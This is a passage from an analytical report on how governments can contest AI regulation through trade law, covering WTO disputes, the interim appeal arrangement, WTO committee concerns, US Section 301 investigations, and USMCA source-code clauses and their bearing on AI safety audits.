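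To discourage the tactic, the EU in 2021 and Brazil in 2022 changed their laws so that they could retaliate against a country that appeals into the void. Other governments negotiate before anyone appeals. A panel issued its report on Türkiye's measures against Chinese electric vehicles in July 2026, and China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked for more time before WTO members consider it, most recently until 17 December.

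### The interim appeal arrangement

More than fifty members, including the EU, China, Japan, Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom, have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Appeals in disputes between participants go to arbitrators, whose award is final. The WTO treaties already allowed arbitration between consenting members, so the arrangement did not need American approval. In July 2025 its arbitrators ruled for the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad.

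China and the EU have both joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), so China could challenge the EU AI Act and get a binding result, and the EU could do the same over China's quotas for domestic chips. Neither could get a binding result against American chip controls, because the United States has not joined.

Members are also discussing whether to make panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void. They held an information session on the idea in October 2026, but Law360 reports that the General Council made no decisions on reform at its meeting that month. Changing the rules would also require consensus.

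### Why DS615 has stayed at consultations

China has been able to request a panel on the American chip controls since February 2023, and it still can, because a request for consultations does not expire. China has not published a full explanation of the delay, so any account of its reasons is partly guesswork.

The fact that the United States would appeal any defeat into the void cannot fully explain why China has not taken the chip controls to a panel. China faced the same prospect in DS623, its challenge to US tax credits, and went ahead with a panel in September 2024. The difference is probably the security exception, which the United States did not invoke over the tax credits. A panel on chips would have to interpret that exception. A narrow reading would count against China's own export bans on gallium and germanium, while a broad one would give the United States a legal victory as well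 as a practical one.

China also loses little by waiting. It has added new American controls to its complaint as they appeared, whereas a panel would have examined a fixed set of rules, some of which Washington has since replaced. An open case can also be a bargaining chip in wider trade talks, though probably a weak one.

### Raising a concern in a WTO committee

Members can also question one another's measures in WTO committees and councils. They do not have to prove a breach, and they can raise draft measures, which a panel would not normally review.

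China used this route at a WTO meeting on 20 and 21 May 2026 to challenge the EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act. According to Feng, China objected that the EU could label companies "high-risk suppliers" on arbitrary, non-technical grounds and exclude them from 18 sectors that use information technology. It argued that this could breach most-favoured-nation and national treatment rules, and that the security exception did not justify it. In April, China's commerce ministry had asked the European Commission in written comments to delete the provisions on "countries posing cybersecurity concerns". The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the EU went ahead.

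The threat probably mattered more than the meeting. A committee discussion does not produce a ruling, and the government being questioned need only answer or say that its bill may still change, as the EU did about another proposal that China criticised that day.

Members raised 241 concerns in the Council for Trade in Goods between 1995 and May 2026, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). The complaining governments reported 46 of them as resolved and 39 as partly resolved, or 35 per cent in total. This is a rough measure of how often raising a concern works. The true figure may be higher, because some governments never reported an outcome, but some concerns may have been resolved for reasons unrelated to the Council.

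### Section 301 investigations

In the United States, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the US Trade Representative (USTR) to act against a foreign practice that denies American rights under a trade agreement, or that is "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and burdens American commerce. JD Supra's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations Of 16 US Trade Partners* (2026) notes that commerce here includes services and investment, so it doesn't matter whether an AI model is a good or a service.

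An "unreasonable" practice need not break any treaty, and the United States itself decides whether the practice is unfair, as DW explains. Companies may petition for an investigation. USTR then publishes a notice, invites comments and may hold hearings. The resulting tariffs can be unrelated to the original complaint, according to *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), a note by the market research firm TrendForce, so a dispute about an AI licence could lead to a tariff on cheese.

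Section 301 has become more important since February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a different law.

#### Which digital rules the United States has targeted

The United States does not appear to have opened a Section 301 case against the EU AI Act or any other AI safety law by early December 2026. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations*, a list whose latest entry dates from March 2026, includes cases on digital services taxes and on Brazil's rules for digital trade and electronic payments, and a petition about Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. The case closest to AI concerns China's industrial policy for semiconductors.

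The pressure on the EU has mostly concerned taxes, fines and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms:

- **December 2025.** USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in reply to EU taxes, fines and lawsuits. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reports that it named Mistral AI, the French developer, among the possible targets. The EU promised to go on enforcing its rules "without discrimination", according to LexisNexis' *U.S. threatens retaliation over 'unreasonable' EU tech regulations* (2025).
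- **July 2026.** American lawmakers asked for an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content (Stanciuc (2026), in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the EU fined Google €890 million. Trump announced an investigation the next day and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley (2026), in *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).
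- **October 2026.** The United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on European steel unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026).

Trump's announcement did not formally start a case. USTR had not published the required notice by 27 July, and the November announcements listed by USTR (2026) concern excess industrial capacity, Brazil and Mexican labour rights, not EU digital rules.

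The AI Act could be next. Like the Digital Markets Act, it is neutrally worded but falls mainly on American companies, and USTR could argue that both laws discriminate in practice. But the AI Act's harshest rules do not apply yet, so there are no large fines for USTR to object to.

#### What the threats have won

The clearest gains concern taxes. Canada's repeal of its digital services tax became law on 26 March 2026, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*, though the decisive pressure came from Trump breaking off trade talks in 2025, not from a Section 301 case. France put a planned rise in its digital tax to 6 per cent on hold. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, cited that example when he said he had "tools" and would use them if necessary (The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Trade Representative* (2026)).

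The United States has got the EU to discuss its platform rules. *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, quotes Greer as saying in April that the Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with Washington "really for the first time ever". Three months later, the Commission still fined Google under the act. By late November, EU leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to Raw Story's *'Tide is turning': EU leaders call Trump's bluff* (2026).

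The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules is not clearly another concession, because the Council of the European Union blamed late technical standards and European companies also wanted a delay.

Brazil did not give way, and after a year-long USTR investigation a 25 per cent duty took effect on 22 July 2026. *US imposing a 25% tariff on some Brazilian imports starting July 22* (Price, 2026) reports that the order exempted coffee, beef and other goods that the United States does not produce or cannot easily replace, which suggests that Washington was also worried about the cost to the United States.

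#### Whether Section 301 tariffs are lawful

WTO members have agreed not to decide for themselves that another member has broken WTO rules. In 1999 a panel accepted Section 301 only because the United States had undertaken not to use it to make such decisions. In 2020 another panel found that Section 301 duties on Chinese goods breached most-favoured-nation treatment and exceeded US tariff ceilings. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear the case, so the report was not adopted.

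Brazil makes similar claims in its new case, DS646, and will probably win, since a duty on one country's goods is hard to reconcile with Article I. The United States will then probably appeal. The duty stays in place during the dispute.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Many newer trade agreements contain a rule that could restrict AI regulation more directly than anything in the WTO treaties. The best-known version, Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), bars a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" the source code of software owned by a person from another member country, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

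An exception lets regulators and courts obtain the code or algorithm "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" (quoted by the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives), subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

#### Do the clauses hinder safety audits?

Supporters of the clause want to stop governments from demanding trade secrets as a condition of market access. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) lists it among the agreement's most important commitments for this reason. A government that obtains a developer's code could pass it to a domestic rival, and the developer might never find out.

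Critics mostly object to how narrow the exception is. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) argues that access limited to a specific investigation comes only after harm has occurred, and that a regulator may need the code to show it has grounds to investigate. It also points out that the clause limits audits by independent experts, on whom countries with few technical staff may depend.

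The first objection is somewhat overstated, because the exception also covers an "inspection" or "examination", and neither word implies that anything has gone wrong. A regulator could argue that each licence application is a specific examination. But a panel might well reject that reading, because if every developer had to hand over its code to get a licence, the exception would leave little of the rule. The second objection is stronger, since the text mentions only regulatory bodies and judicial authorities.

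Much depends on what a safety audit of an AI model actually needs:

| What the regulator demands before release | Probable position under Article 19.16 |
|---|---|
| Access to the model through an API, to test its answers | Allowed, because the tester never sees any code |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | Allowed |
| A copy of the weights | Unclear, because weights are not code that somebody wrote |
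| The program that trained the model, from every developer | Prohibited, unless licensing counts as a specific examination |
| The same program, from one developer after an accident | Allowed under the exception |

Irion (2022) says the source code clauses may put at risk, among other things, auditors' access to technical interfaces, through which they can compare inputs with outputs. The USMCA's wording seems unlikely to have that effect for an ordinary API. Model weights are a harder case, because a developer would say that they embody the algorithm, while the regulator would reply that the clause protects only an algorithm "expressed in" source code.

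The best argument against the clauses is that governments signing them now give up a power whose value they do not yet know. The Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024) notes that nobody can yet tell what an effective audit of a complex AI system will look like, or how much developers will have to disclose. It recommends removing or revising the clauses.

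The United States has changed its position on source-code rules. In 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for one in the WTO talks on electronic commerce, to keep room for its own regulation, and the resulting agreement does not include such a rule. The USMCA's source-code clause remains in force. On 1 July 2026 Washington declined to renew the agreement in its current form, which led to annual reviews but did not end it. American technology companies want the USMCA's digital rules extended, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* (2025). The Canadian policy magazine Policy Options (2026) criticises Canada for entering the negotiations with no AI law of its own to defend.

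A breach of the USMCA clause would also be easier to punish than a breach of GATT, because a losing government cannot block a USMCA panel's ruling by appealing it. After a panel ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified maize in December 2024, Mexico withdrew them within two months.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Who can use it | What must be proved | Pressure on the regulating state |
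|---|---|---|---|
| WTO case between members of the interim arrangement | Either government | A breach of WTO rules | A binding ruling, then authorised retaliation |
| WTO case against a state outside it | Any member | The same | A published report that the loser can freeze |
| WTO committee | Any member | Nothing | Questions from other governments, often repeated |
| Section 301 | The United States, sometimes after a company's petition | Unfairness and a burden on American commerce, as judged by USTR | Tariffs on any goods, or limits on services |
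| Source-code clause | Parties to the trade agreement | A demand for code as a condition of sale or use | Under the USMCA, a final ruling, then loss of trade benefits |

The most powerful route is a form of retaliation that requires the least independent proof, and only one country has it. China can also retaliate, and often does, but a small country with a good case against a large one can do little beyond raising the matter in WTO committees and publicizing a panel report.

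### Whether unenforceable rules still shape AI laws

The ban on rewarding companies for buying domestic goods is one of the clearest rules in the WTO treaties, and the United States did not deny breaking it in DS623. Naidu argues that the EU's proposed Industrial Accelerator Act, which ties public support to European content, follows the same design. Governments that disregard such a clear rule may not worry much about the finer points of "less favourable treatment" for AI models.

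A domestic-content rule exists to favour domestic goods, so a government can comply only by giving up its aim. With a safety rule, a regulator gives up little by removing an exemption for a national champion, accepting a competent foreign test result or publishing a draft early, and these changes may even improve the law. Governments are much more likely to follow unenforceable rules when they lose little by doing so. The EU notified its AI Act to other WTO members and answered China's questions about it years after the Appellate Body had stopped working, though it could have ignored them.

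Section 301 probably weakens this habit, because complying with WTO law does not protect a government from it. European officials drafting an AI rule have reason to worry more about objections from American companies than about Article III:4. They might, for example, be tempted to treat American developers more leniently than Chinese ones in return for lower steel tariffs. That would very likely breach the most-favoured-nation rule, and China, unlike the United States, could pursue a case against the EU to a binding ruling.
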